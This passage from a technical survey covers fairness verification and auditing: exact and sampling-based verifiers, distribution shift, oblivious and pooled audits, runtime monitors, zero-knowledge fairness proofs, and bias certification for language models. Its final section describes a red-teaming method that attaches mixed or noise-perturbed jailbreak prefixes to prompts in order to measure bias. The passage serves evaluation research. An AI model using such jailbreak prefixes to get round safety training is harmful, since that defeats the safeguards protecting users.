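On the last two problems, PV produced a proof about twenty times faster than VeriFair produced a probable verdict. Certainty therefore does not always take longer, at least with the tools as published. The result is weaker evidence about the methods themselves, because VeriFair's 111 seconds would shrink to less than half a second if compiling sped it up 300-fold here too.

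In a second test, Boetius and colleagues compared PV with ε-ProVe (Marzari and colleagues, 2024) on the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which each have five inputs and 300 neurons. The task was to bound the share of inputs on which a network breaks a safety rule, with all inputs equally likely. ε-ProVe uses random samples to identify safe regions of the input space and returns an upper bound on the violation rate that holds with 99.9% confidence. PV returns lower and upper bounds that are guaranteed to hold.

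Across 36 networks, PV had the tighter upper bound within a minute on 16, and ε-ProVe had it on the other 20. On 13 of PV's 16, PV was faster as well. A selection:

| Network | PV after 10 s | PV after 60 s | ε-ProVe, upper bound | ε-ProVe, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,3 | 0.52% to 3.45% | 1.00% to 2.68% | 3.58% | 55 s |
| 5,6 | 0.20% to 4.41% | 0.98% to 3.02% | 4.82% | 74 s |
| 4,3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 2.43% | 41 s |
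| 3,7 | 0% to 5.76% | 0% to 3.32% | 0.91% | 30 s |
| 4,2 | 0% to 2.64% | 0% to 1.37% | 0.00% | 1 s |

ε-ProVe did best on networks that rarely or never break the rule. For four of them it returned a bound of 0.00% in one second, while PV's upper bounds after a minute were still between 0.5% and 1.4%.

PV looks better in the paper's main text than in these figures. The main text covers only three of the networks, and PV beats ε-ProVe within ten seconds on two of them. But the ε-ProVe results there differ from those in the larger comparison. For example, the result for network 4,3 is 3.61% after 65 seconds in the main text but 2.43% after 41 seconds in the larger comparison. Boetius and colleagues call the three networks outliers.

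Random sampling estimates a violation rate faster than either tool, taking seconds to run a million inputs through a network of this size. ε-ProVe does extra work because it also has to identify where a network is safe. For network 4,3, the exact rate is 1.43%, and a million runs would typically give an upper bound of about 1.47% with 99.9% confidence. PV's certain upper bound was still 1.75% after an hour, so certainty takes at least several hundred times as long on this task.

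The 99.9% applies to each network separately, so over 36 networks the chance that at least one bound is wrong could be as high as 3.6%.

### What drives the cost

White-box methods that divide up the input space spend most of their effort on boxes that the decision boundary crosses. With $d$ numerical inputs and boxes of side $h$, a smooth boundary crosses roughly $1/h^{d-1}$ boxes, and their total probability is roughly proportional to $h$. To settle a case with margin $m$, the verifier has to shrink this undecided probability to about the size of $m$. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, whatever the number of inputs. So, roughly,

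$$\text{boxes} \propto \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{d-1}, \qquad \text{samples} \propto \left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{2}.$$

Halving the margin quadruples the number of samples needed. It also doubles the number of boxes for two inputs, quadruples it for three, and multiplies it by 16 for five. By this estimate, as the margin narrows, the number of boxes grows more slowly than the number of samples for fewer than three inputs and faster for more than three.

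PV's results on ACAS Xu fit the estimate fairly well. Boetius and colleagues report the width of PV's interval after a minute and after an hour for five problems, all with five inputs. If the width shrinks at a steady rate, halving it takes 15 to 19 times as long on three of the problems, about eight times as long on another and about four times as long on the last. The estimate counts only inputs that affect the decision, so a classifier with a dozen attributes, most of them nearly irrelevant, can be much easier to verify than the formula predicts for a dozen inputs.

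| Change to the problem | Effect on PV | Effect on VeriFair |
|---|---|---|
| One more attribute that affects decisions | Many more boxes | Slightly slower runs |
| Larger network, same decisions | Slower bounds | Slower runs |
| More intricate decision boundary | More boxes | None |
| Half the margin | About $2^{d-1}$ times the boxes | Four times the samples |
| Group one-tenth as common | A few more cuts | Ten times the draws |
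| $\Delta$ ten times smaller | None | A few percent more samples |

Rare groups slow VeriFair because it usually has to draw and discard non-members one by one. If group membership is an input, PV can split on it and exclude all non-members at once. Bastani and colleagues note that FairSquare can do worse than PV on rare groups because its step-function approximation of the population's density may be poor where the group lies, and the boxes it picks may then contain very little actual probability.

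The form of the fairness condition also affects the running time and the result. VeriFair took 111 seconds to check demographic parity for the three-input network on the constrained population model, but only 0.35 seconds to check path-specific causal fairness with education as the permitted attribute. The causal condition limits the *difference* between two rates, so low rates do not require extra precision. The largest decision tree and the six-attribute linear classifier also passed VeriFair's check of the causal condition, although both fail demographic parity under the same population model.

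### Failures that both kinds share

If the selection ratio equals the threshold exactly, FairSquare, PV and VeriFair can all run forever. Bastani and colleagues note that numerical methods, like sampling, also slow down near the threshold. Boetius and colleagues suggest raising the threshold slightly. That helps when a ratio is exactly 0.8 by design, but the verifier then has to resolve a tiny margin, which may take impractically long.

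A user can avoid the problem by asking for an interval instead of a verdict. PV's bounds are valid whenever it stops, and VeriFair's inequality holds at every sample size simultaneously. After an hour, either tool could report that the ratio lies between, say, 0.79 and 0.81, which is often all an employer or regulator needs.

A selection rate of zero for the advantaged group defeats all three tools too.

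### Is a one-in-ten-billion risk as good as a proof?

Albarghouthi and colleagues chose exact methods for FairSquare because they wanted proofs. Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that hold with certainty for high-risk uses such as education, medicine and aviation. But Bastani and colleagues argue that an error probability of $10^{-10}$ is small enough to ignore.

In ten runs on the whole benchmark, all 390 of VeriFair's verdicts were correct. The case for VeriFair still rests on its theorem, because these runs are weak evidence of an error rate of $10^{-10}$. A tool that erred once in 400 verdicts on average would have a 38% chance of getting all 390 right.

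The theorem makes the risk negligible, even if someone tries to exploit it. With $\Delta = 0.05$, a company with an unfair program could rerun VeriFair until it returned "fair", which would take about 20 attempts in the worst case. With $\Delta = 10^{-10}$, a million attempts would have at most a one in 10,000 chance of success.

Proofs produced by software carry small risks. For example, PV's bounds ignore rounding errors. VeriFair runs the actual program, including its rounding, but assumes that the computer's pseudorandom numbers behave like independent draws. Either tool may also contain a bug. Nobody has measured these risks, but the chance of a programming error in a research prototype is surely greater than one in ten billion.

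A proof still has two practical advantages. Outsiders can recheck FairSquare's list of boxes without trusting whoever ran the tool, and only a proof can establish that something never happens. For an ordinary threshold on a selection ratio, though, the difference between an error probability of $10^{-10}$ and zero is too small to affect the choice of method.

### Where the population model comes from

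In the 39 problems, whether a classifier passes often depends on the population model. All 13 classifiers pass when attributes are independent, but seven of them (three trees and four linear classifiers) fail under either Bayesian network.

The passes were predictable. If sex is independent of every other attribute, women and men have identical distributions of education, age and income from capital, so a program that does not use sex must treat the two groups identically on average, and its ratio is 1. The two classifiers that use sex pass because Albarghouthi and colleagues modified them to favour women. An employer who could choose the population model could assume independence and get a valid proof of fairness for any program that ignores sex.

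Smaller details of the assumed population can also change a verdict. Requiring that nobody's years of education exceed their age changed no verdict among the 13, but ruling out negative ages and other impossible values changed the three-input network's verdict from "fair" to "unfair" in the PV tests. VeriFair had passed the network with an error probability of $10^{-10}$ and PV had proved it fair, and both results were correct for a population that included those impossible values.

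Bastani and colleagues say that population models are easy to obtain by fitting, for example, a Bayesian network or a generative neural network to data. To build the Bayesian network in their MiniACSIncome benchmark, Boetius and colleagues first decided which variables depend directly on which others. They then went through the variables in order. For each combination of values of the variables it depends on, they gave a variable the frequencies found in the matching records. To model the education of white men, for instance, they used the education levels of the white men in the data.

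When a variable has many parents or a parent has many values, few records are left to estimate each distribution. Boetius and colleagues therefore grouped ages into three bands (17 to 34, 35 to 59 and 60 to 95) wherever another variable depended on age. Marital status needs three distributions, one per band, instead of the 78 that exact ages would have required. They compared 10,000 generated people with the real records, variable by variable and pair by pair, and found a reasonably good match. This check cannot detect errors in how three or more variables combine. The roughly 100,000 census records cover fewer than one in 23,000 of the 2.4 billion possible combinations of values, and the assumed structure of the network determines the probabilities of the rest.

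Even a model with the right structure contains estimates. In the hiring example, women average 10 years of experience and the program passes at a threshold of 0.85, but it would fail if the true average were 9.7 years. Suppose the figure of 10 came from a survey of 1,000 women. With a standard deviation of 5 years, such a survey overestimates the average by enough to reverse the verdict about 4% of the time. Neither a proof nor drawing 329,000 samples per group to reduce VeriFair's own error to $10^{-10}$ would lower that 4%.

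Boetius and colleagues warn against fitting the population model to the data that trained the network, although their own benchmark does this. For real use, they recommend that experts in the field build the model carefully. They add that an auditor could design it adversarially, looking for plausible populations in which the program fails.

VeriFair can also work without a population model, since it needs only a stream of people. Bastani and colleagues propose running it on real applicants as they arrive and withdrawing the program if VeriFair finds it unfair. The program may treat people unfairly until enough of them have applied for VeriFair to detect this. The guarantee also assumes that all the applicants come from the same distribution, which is doubtful if it takes years for enough people to apply.

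### When the population shifts

A verdict about last year's applicants may not hold for this year's, though some changes are harmless. If the share of women doubles but the women are otherwise like those before, the two selection rates stay the same and so does their ratio. A change *within* a group, such as a fall in women's average experience, can move the ratio in either direction.

Several papers offer guarantees that still hold after a limited shift in the population. Nobody can model in advance a shift that depends on social dynamics or future events, so *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) assumes that an adversary picks the new population from within a known distance of the old one. It then bounds how much group fairness can deteriorate, whatever causes the shift.

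The hiring example shows how such a bound works. A common measure of distance is *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any one event. "Hired" is an event, so if each group's distribution shifts by at most $\gamma$, its selection rate changes by at most $\gamma$:

$$\text{new selection ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{s_{\text{women}} - \gamma}{\min(1,\; s_{\text{men}} + \gamma)}.$$

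With selection rates of 0.845 and 0.978, the ratio is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.8 for any shift up to $\gamma = 0.045$. If the threshold is 0.85, the guarantee holds only for shifts up to 0.0075. A narrow margin therefore makes a verdict less robust to shift, as well as harder to establish.

Bounds of this kind are conservative because they allow for the worst shift of a given size. A total variation of 0.045 corresponds to a fall of about 0.56 years in women's average experience. If that were the only change, the program would stay above 0.8 until the average fell by 1.2 years.

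*Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition* (2022) instead certifies an upper limit on the model's *loss*, a measure of its errors, over all "fair" populations within a chosen distance of the training data. A population counts as fair if its groups have equal base rates, such as the same share of people who would repay a loan. The paper covers two cases. In *general shifting*, anything about the population may change. In *sensitive shifting*, only the proportions of the groups and of the outcomes within them may change, while the other characteristics of people with a given group and outcome keep the same distribution.

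No certificate exists if the chosen distance is too small to reach any fair population. This is a real limitation, because the paper calls unfair training data the typical case. Suppose the data has equal numbers of men and women, and 40% of the men and 20% of the women would repay. The nearest population with equal repayment rates is about 0.07 from the data in total variation distance, so a user who allows less than that gets no certificate. A low loss doesn't guarantee a selection ratio above 0.8 either, so this certificate cannot replace a check of demographic parity.

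*FairDP* (2023), which combines a fairness certificate with privacy-protecting training, assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution. Its experiments also break that assumption by changing how often each combination of group and outcome occurs. The certified limits still held under some of these shifts, which is encouraging but shown only for particular datasets. A limit with plenty of slack will hold under a moderate shift, but a user can't learn from the certificate how large a shift is too large.

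A drawback of total variation for data about people is that it counts a one-week change in someone's experience as much as a ten-year change. *Wasserstein distance* also accounts for the size of each change. In its simplest form, it is the smallest average change per person that turns one population into the other. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) audits group fairness under shifts measured this way. Its bounds depend on the size of the shift, each group's share of the population and how concentrated that group's members are near the decision boundary.

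Fairness is fragile under this measure because of people near the boundary. The hiring program rejects most women with five years of experience or less and hires everyone above that. An adversary can make the program fail at 0.85 just by lowering the experience of women slightly above five years to exactly five. This requires changing only about 1.4% of women, none of whom loses more than 3.5 months. Averaged over all women, the change is less than one day. If every woman's experience fell by the same amount, each would have to lose about 3.4 months to cause the same failure.

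Real populations seldom shift in such a targeted way, but applicants who learn where a cut-off lies do adjust what they report, and that moves people across it. Whichever distance a certificate uses, someone has to decide how large a shift to allow for. Comparing applicant records from successive years gives a starting point, but a recession or a new recruitment campaign can cause a larger shift than any in those records.

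## Auditing a deployed model from outside

Regulators and customers can rarely inspect a company's model weights, so outside audits are usually black-box. The auditor sends the model a set of records, notes the group and the decision for each, and compares the groups' selection rates. Auditors often report the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two selection rates, instead of their ratio. In the hiring example the gap is 0.978 − 0.845, or about 0.133. The estimate is valid only if the model gives the auditor the same decisions it would give the public.

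### A fixed audit set and the population

An auditor can compute the gap in acceptance rates on a fixed audit set by counting. If the model accepts 196 of 200 men and 169 of 200 women, the gap on those 400 records is exactly 0.135. To make a claim about the population, the auditor must also have drawn the records at random from that population and must use a concentration inequality to allow for sampling error.

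Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.1. The hiring program exceeds it, but roughly one in eight audits of 200 random men and 200 random women will show a gap of 0.1 or less. That result is accurate for the 400 applicants sampled but not for the population. More records would make this error rarer only if they came from the population being audited. A million records from another country's labour market would give a very precise estimate of the gap in that market instead.

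### Oblivious audits

Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, propose a safeguard in which the provider never learns which answers the auditor reads. The audit has four steps:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on a large *candidate set* of records, for example from a public dataset.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them, stores the decisions in a table and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the table's contents.
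3. The auditor picks an audit set at random from the candidate set and reads the decisions for those records by *private information retrieval*.
4. The auditor computes the gap on the audit set and passes the model if the gap is at most a tolerance $\varepsilon$.

Private information retrieval works by calculating with encrypted numbers. To read the third column of the table, the auditor writes a list with a 1 in third place and 0 everywhere else, encrypts it and sends it to the provider. The provider cannot decrypt the list, but can multiply the table by it to produce an encrypted copy of the third column, which only the auditor can decrypt. The digest lets the auditor check that the provider used the same table throughout.

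The statistical guarantee links the gap on the audit set, $d_S$, to the gap on the candidate set, $d_C$. If the smaller group has $n_{\min}$ members in the audit set, then

$$\Pr\big[\,|d_S - d_C| \ge \gamma\,\big] \;\le\; 4\,e^{-\gamma^2 n_{\min}/2}.$$

With 2,000 members of each group, the two gaps differ by less than 0.067 with at least 95% probability. This bound is conservative. Godinot and colleagues tried seven combinations of dataset and protected attribute, with a tolerance of half the model's true gap. In all seven, the formula's bound on sampling error at 80% confidence exceeded the tolerance, so it could not have guaranteed a pass even for a model with no gap on the candidate set.

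The auditor also includes a few reference records for which it already knows the public answer. If the table gives a different answer for any of them, it doesn't match what the public gets. In simulations with 50 reference records, hiding the audit set raised the chance of detecting altered answers from 68% to 90% on COMPAS, a dataset of American criminal defendants, with race as the protected attribute. On data about credit-card customers, with gender as the protected attribute, the chance rose from 20% to 36%. On a hate-speech dataset, the chance was still below 3%.

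Reading one answer took 1.1 milliseconds from a 128-kilobyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gigabyte table. At the faster speed, reading the 6,750 answers in the credit-card audit would take about seven seconds. These times exclude preparation, when the provider has to run its model on the whole candidate set, which in the tests was twice the size of the audit set.

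The protocol assumes that a regulator can oblige the provider to take part and that the candidate set represents the population, since the cryptographic guarantee does not cover people outside that set. The provider also knows the candidate set. An auditor could hide it by sending encrypted records for the model to process directly, but Godinot and colleagues consider that to require too much computation for now.

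### When the owner updates the model

An audit's verdict applies to one version of a model, but it carries over to a replacement whose gap is close enough to the original's. If an audit found a gap of 0.07 and the limit is 0.10, any replacement whose gap is within 0.03 of the original's also passes. This condition is much weaker than requiring the replacement to make the same decisions, because two models can have equal gaps and disagree about most applicants.

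*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) builds an audit around this condition. The owner declares a class of models that it may switch to, such as random forests. The auditor collects decisions from the current model and looks for members of the class whose gap is within $\varepsilon$ of the current model's. These members form the *prospect class*. A *weak* audit has to find one of them, and a *strong* audit all of them. Yan and Zhang (2022) had proposed requiring the new model to give the same answers as the old one on a set of test records. According to Ajarra and Basu, those records nearly determine the whole model, so the owner could hardly change anything.

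Estimating the current gap takes the same number of samples whatever the owner plans to do next. The search for replacements takes more, because the sample has to give accurate gaps for every candidate at once. For a finite class $\mathcal F$ and an error probability $\delta$, a weak audit needs a number of samples on the order of

$$\frac{18}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8\,|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

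If we take the constants at face value and set $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both to 0.05, a class of 1,000 models requires about 86,000 samples and a class of a million requires about 136,000. The number of candidates affects the sample size much less than the precision does.

A neural network with adjustable weights belongs to an infinite class, so counting models no longer works. Learning theory measures such a class by its *VC dimension*, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For straight-line classifiers in a plane this is three, because a line can separate three points in all eight ways but cannot do the same for any four. Ajarra and Basu argue that an auditor of demographic parity can ignore differences between labellings that produce the same gap between groups. If two of the three points are women and one is a man, the eight labellings produce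 only five different gaps. Their *SP dimension* (for "statistical parity", or demographic parity) counts gaps instead of labellings, which gives $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ here instead of $\log_2 8 = 3$.

The number of samples needed for a weak audit grows in proportion to the SP dimension divided by $\varepsilon^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. The upper bound is higher when the groups make up unequal shares of the samples, and with a 10/90 split it is about 2.8 times as high as with an even split. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number of samples is enough.

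The argument relies on a doubtful lemma, which implies that a largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way cannot come entirely from one group. Straight-line classifiers that use college rank and experience but ignore gender are a counterexample, since they can label three women in all eight ways. The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is standard, but the exact role of the SP dimension may need correcting.

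In the experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with either a neural network or a random forest and drew a finite number of candidates from each class. With 1,000 labelled records, they estimated the share of matching candidates to within 0.005. Their estimate of the gap was off by 0.023 on COMPAS and by 0.008 on a dataset of student performance. Both errors exceed 0.005, although the paper's text states that the method stays below that tolerance.

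### Pooling several auditors' evidence

A single auditor may not have enough suitable records. Real job applications and patient files are confidential, and hospitals, employers and charities each hold only some of them. These organizations can combine their evidence without sharing any records, because the gap in acceptance rates between two groups depends only on the number of records from each group and the number accepted from each.

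The auditors have to add up these counts before computing a gap. Averaging their separate gaps can give a badly wrong answer:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor 1 | 90 of 100 | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Auditor 2 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 100 | 0 |
| Both together | 91 of 110 | 19 of 110 | 0.65 |

This is Simpson's paradox. Both auditors find equal rates, but most of the women are in the pool where the model rejects nearly everyone. Anyone who has chosen demographic parity as the standard has to use the combined figure. An employer might reply that the two pools are different jobs and should be compared separately, which is a reasonable argument against choosing that standard.

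*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulation in which 20 auditors each estimated the gap in how often a language model flags comments about different religions as toxic. When the auditors had similar comments, the middle 90% of their estimates covered a range of 0.14. When their comments differed strongly, the range was 1.81, close to the maximum of 2 for a gap that must lie between −1 and 1. Many auditors also got the direction of the gap wrong. Adding up the auditors' counts recovers the exact gap for all their comments combined.

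Some auditors may report false counts, which would make the sum unreliable. Common remedies, such as taking the median, discard unusual reports, including those from honest auditors with unusual populations. Biswas and colleagues built AUDITOPUS, which instead compares each auditor's counts with the same auditor's earlier counts. The audit proceeds in rounds with a fixed number of queries, and honest auditors sample from the same records every time, so their counts stay consistent. AUDITOPUS gives less weight to auditors whose counts are inconsistent.

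With 23% of auditors dishonest, the error in the gap stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, compared with up to 0.26 for the standard remedies. Even with 49% dishonest, AUDITOPUS never passed a model that was moderately or very unfair. It was less reliable for models close to the limit, where a small error reverses the verdict. The design assumes that the honest auditors' records together represent the population, that the auditors know each other's identities, and that the dishonest ones do not coordinate.

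### Monitoring decisions as they happen

A *runtime monitor* runs alongside the deployed program and updates its fairness estimate after every real decision. It needs no population model, and neither does VeriFair when run on real applicants. Aws Albarghouthi and Samuel Vinitsky introduced such monitors in 2019 under the name *fairness-aware programming*. A programmer writes the fairness condition next to the decision function, and the system checks it as the function runs.

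That method treats applicants as independent draws from a fixed population. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) models the whole process as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, so each event can depend on the previous one. In its lending example, the chain moves from a start state to an applicant with a certain group and credit score, then to "granted" or "refused", and back to the start. The monitor counts these moves, estimates their probabilities and combines the estimates into an interval for the fairness measure. Each update takes less than a millisecond. For most group fairness conditions, the intervals were much narrower than those of the 2019 method, but the 2019 method can also express individual fairness.

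The monitor may see an applicant's group but not the credit score. *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness under Partial Observations* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, covers such cases but requires stronger assumptions. The process must already have settled into its long-run behaviour, and the user must know an upper limit on how long its starting point noticeably affects it.

Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees. A *pointwise sound* monitor has, for example, a 95% chance of being right at any one moment chosen in advance. A *uniformly sound* monitor produces a confidence sequence, so users can act as soon as it shows a violation, but its intervals are wider.

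These monitors assume that the underlying probabilities stay the same. Suppose the hiring program runs for a year with equal numbers of applicants each month, and then an update cuts the women's selection rate from 0.845 to 0.6. A month later, the selection ratio over all 13 months is still about 0.84, although the ratio for the updated program is 0.61. *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi, Kueffner and Mallik, 2023) covers populations that change in response to the decisions, but only with the pointwise guarantee.

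General monitoring tools are awkward to use for fairness. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends RTLola, a language for computing statistics on incoming data, with conditional probabilities, so that a user can write a condition like demographic parity concisely.

A monitor can only give a warning, and it must observe many decisions first. A monitor using the betting method with the best possible bet size and a 5% risk of a false alarm would need roughly 670 women and 670 men to establish that the hiring program's ratio is below 0.9. By then, the program would have rejected about 100 of those women. Henzinger and colleagues have also developed tools that change individual decisions to keep a program fair, but these require knowing the exact probabilities of the program's inputs and outputs. Some conditions are hard to monitor. For example, equal opportunity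 in lending compares applicants who would repay, but a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

White-box methods need the weights, which companies treat as trade secrets. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method for proving that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The owner first publishes a *commitment*, a short string that hides the weights and that no one could feasibly match to different weights. The owner then proves a statement about the committed weights, and can also prove that each later decision came from the same model. An update changes the weights, so it requires a new commitment and a new proof.

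*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) gives each customer a personal certificate containing a distance. Everyone whose other attributes are within that distance of the customer's gets the same decision, whatever their protected attribute. To find the distance, the algorithm starts in the polytope around the customer's record where the ReLU network is linear, and moves outwards until it reaches the decision boundary. It repeats this for every value of the protected attribute and reports the smallest distance. As printed, the algorithm measures each version of the customer separately, so it also needs a check that all versions get the same decision, because a woman and an otherwise identical man could both be far from the boundary but on opposite sides of it.

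Certificates for individual customers do not add up to a proof of demographic parity. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, aim at the gap itself. Their method uses the weights and two published statistics for each attribute: the difference $\delta_i$ between the groups' means, and the largest distance $\Delta_i$ of anyone from their group's mean. For a logistic regression with weights $w_i$, the fairness score is

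$$\frac14\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big| \;+\; \frac12 \sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i.$$

The factor 1/4 is the steepest slope of the sigmoid. The score is an upper limit on the difference between the groups' average outputs. That difference equals the gap in selection rates only if the model accepts each person with a probability equal to its output.

The limit is also very loose. Suppose a model uses only years of experience, with a weight of 0.2, the groups' means differ by 5 years, and nobody is more than 15 years from their group's mean. The score is then 0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75, but no gap can exceed 1. All 18 models for which Zhang and colleagues report scores had true gaps of at most 0.25, but their scores ranged from 1.17 to 2,022. The owner therefore proves that the score is correct, but the score puts no useful limit on the gap.

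Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest comparing scores only between models of the same design, since fairer models had lower scores. But the score does not fall in proportion to the gap. Of two neural networks for predicting income, one had a gap of 0.095 and a score of 57.0, while the other had a gap of just 0.007 but still scored 54.8.

An owner can instead prove the model's decisions on every record in a fixed dataset, which establishes the exact gap for that dataset. This took 40 seconds for a small income network and about 45,000 records, compared with half a second for FairZK. The slower proof seems far more useful for a network of that size, but it would take years for networks with tens of millions of parameters.

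*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) introduces PANDA, a system that proves bounds computed by CROWN, the method that PV uses on each box. The owner runs CROWN as usual and then proves only that the results satisfy the necessary equations and inequalities. The difficult part is showing that a straight line stays above or below a curved activation function over a whole interval. For S-shaped functions, it is enough to check the two ends of the interval and the two points where the curve has the same slope as the line.

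The table compares proving times on different computers.

| System | What the owner proves | Network | Proving time | Checking time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | Same decision near one record | At most 10 hidden neurons | 1.2 min | Seconds | 44 KB |
| PANDA | Same decision near one record | 10 hidden neurons | 35 s | 1.2 s | 4 MB |
| PANDA | Same decision near one record | 2.9 million parameters, ReLU | 226 s | 10 s | 17 MB |
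| PANDA | Same decision near one record | 2.9 million parameters, tanh | 334 s | 14 s | 32 MB |
| FairZK | Fairness score | 808,000 parameters | 3.5 s | 0.5 s | 412 MB |
| FairZK | Fairness score | 47 million parameters | 343 s | 16 s | 1,175 MB |

PANDA tested robustness, and its largest networks recognise handwritten digits. Its proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers and reveal the number and size of the layers. The tested code also used simpler cryptographic components, which do not fully hide the weights. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the full versions would increase the proving time by a small constant factor.

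None of the three systems yet proves a useful limit on the demographic parity gap. PANDA could in principle do so by following PV, dividing the input space into boxes and producing one proof for each. The quickest proofs in PANDA's tests took about 20 seconds, so at that rate a verdict that needs 1,000 boxes would take more than five hours to prove.

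## Language models and their random outputs

A classifier always gives the same record the same decision, so the only randomness is in who applies. A language model's responses are also random, because it generates them one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random according to probabilities it computes for its whole vocabulary. An employer who asks it twice whether to interview the same applicant may get one "yes" and one "no".

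### Two sources of randomness

Let $D_g$ be a distribution of prompts about members of group $g$, such as CVs with a request to recommend or reject the applicant. Let $M(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with text $y$, and let $\varphi(y)$ be 1 if that text is favourable and 0 otherwise. The selection rate then averages over both the prompt and the response:

$$s_g = \sum_x D_g(x) \sum_y M(y \mid x)\,\varphi(y).$$

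Demographic parity still requires the ratio of two such rates to reach $\tau$.

Suppose the model recommends half of the women with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5, so their selection rate is 0.7. If a tester draws a new prompt for each response, the responses are independent and each is "yes" with probability 0.7, so VeriFair and the betting method work unchanged. A thousand responses to a single prompt would instead give a precise estimate of that prompt's probability, 0.9 or 0.5.

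Comparing pairs of prompts is harder. If the model recommends an applicant with probability 0.7 whether the CV has a man's or a woman's name, single responses to the two versions will still differ 42% of the time. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), an audit of GPT-4 and a Llama model, used one response for each combination of prompt and identity. Its low temperature setting, which makes likely tokens even more likely, reduces this noise, but one response per combination is not enough to measure how much remains.

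Dependency fairness therefore has to compare distributions of responses. For two prompts $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in the group mentioned, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, require

$$\Pr[H(Y) = h \mid x] \approx \Pr[H(Y) = h \mid x'] \quad \text{for all } h,$$

where $H(Y)$ is the content of the response $Y$, including its recommendations, assumptions and tone.

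Even a real difference between the two versions may have little to do with the group. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Rewording a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The paper also reanalysed a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% level. The same method did find a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Changed answers matter less for demographic parity, because the selection rates stay equal if as many answers change in women's favour as against them.

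### Prompts as a population

A population model for job applicants needs only a dozen or so attributes, many of which a census covers, but a prompt can be any text. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are roughly $10^{10{,}000}$ possible prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens. There is no census of what people ask, and users change their prompts once they learn what works. Some answers should also depend on a person's demographic group, for example when the question is how to prepare for becoming a parent. Chaudhary and colleagues exclude such prompts.

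Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, assembled 120,640 pairs of prompts on 1,438 topics because earlier collections were small and relied on templates. An auditor can sample at random from even a large collection like this, but the guarantee covers only the collection, which may not resemble real use.

Another approach is to write the population as a program, as FairSquare does for applicants. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. A Lumos program picks random parts of a graph, whose nodes might be questions or facts, and inserts them into a template to make a prompt. Anyone can then check exactly which prompts a guarantee covers, but the programmer still chooses the probabilities.

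The condition $\varphi$ is also harder to evaluate for language models. A classifier outputs a decision, but someone has to judge whether a paragraph is favourable or biased. The judge is often another model, which may itself be biased. Demir and colleagues found that a reward model, which scores the quality of responses, gave the same response a higher score when the prompt described a white or male person.

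### Certificates of counterfactual bias

Chaudhary and colleagues certify a model's behaviour on one pair of prompts at a time, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. They draw a random prefix, put it in front of both prompts, sample a response to each and give the two responses to a bias detector. After 50 repetitions, they compute a 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability that the detector finds no bias. The population consists of the possible prefixes, which come from one of three distributions:

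- random sequences of tokens;
- mixtures of *jailbreaks*, which are texts written to get around a model's safety training. The program keeps one well-known jailbreak, inserts instructions from others at random and occasionally replaces a token;
- a single jailbreak with random noise added to its *embedding*, the numbers that represent it inside the model.

For five of the nine models tested, the table shows the average bounds over 250 pairs about professions and gender, and the share of unbiased results without a prefix.

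| Model | No prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks | Noisy jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | 0.93 to 1 |
| Mistral, 7B | 100% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.22 to 0.42 | 0.30 to 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.83 | not possible |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 0.92 to 1 | 0.80 to 0.96 | not possible |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 0.93 to 1 | 0.92 to 1 | not possible |

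The lower bounds here cannot exceed 0.93, the value when all 50 results are unbiased. A test without prefixes would have rated all five models as nearly perfect. For GPT-4, even the unmodified jailbreak left 99.9% of results unbiased, and only the mixtures revealed a problem. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't show how current models behave.

The bias detector for this test agreed with human judgement in 76% of cases, and the intervals do not account for its errors. A model that refuses to answer also counts as unbiased.

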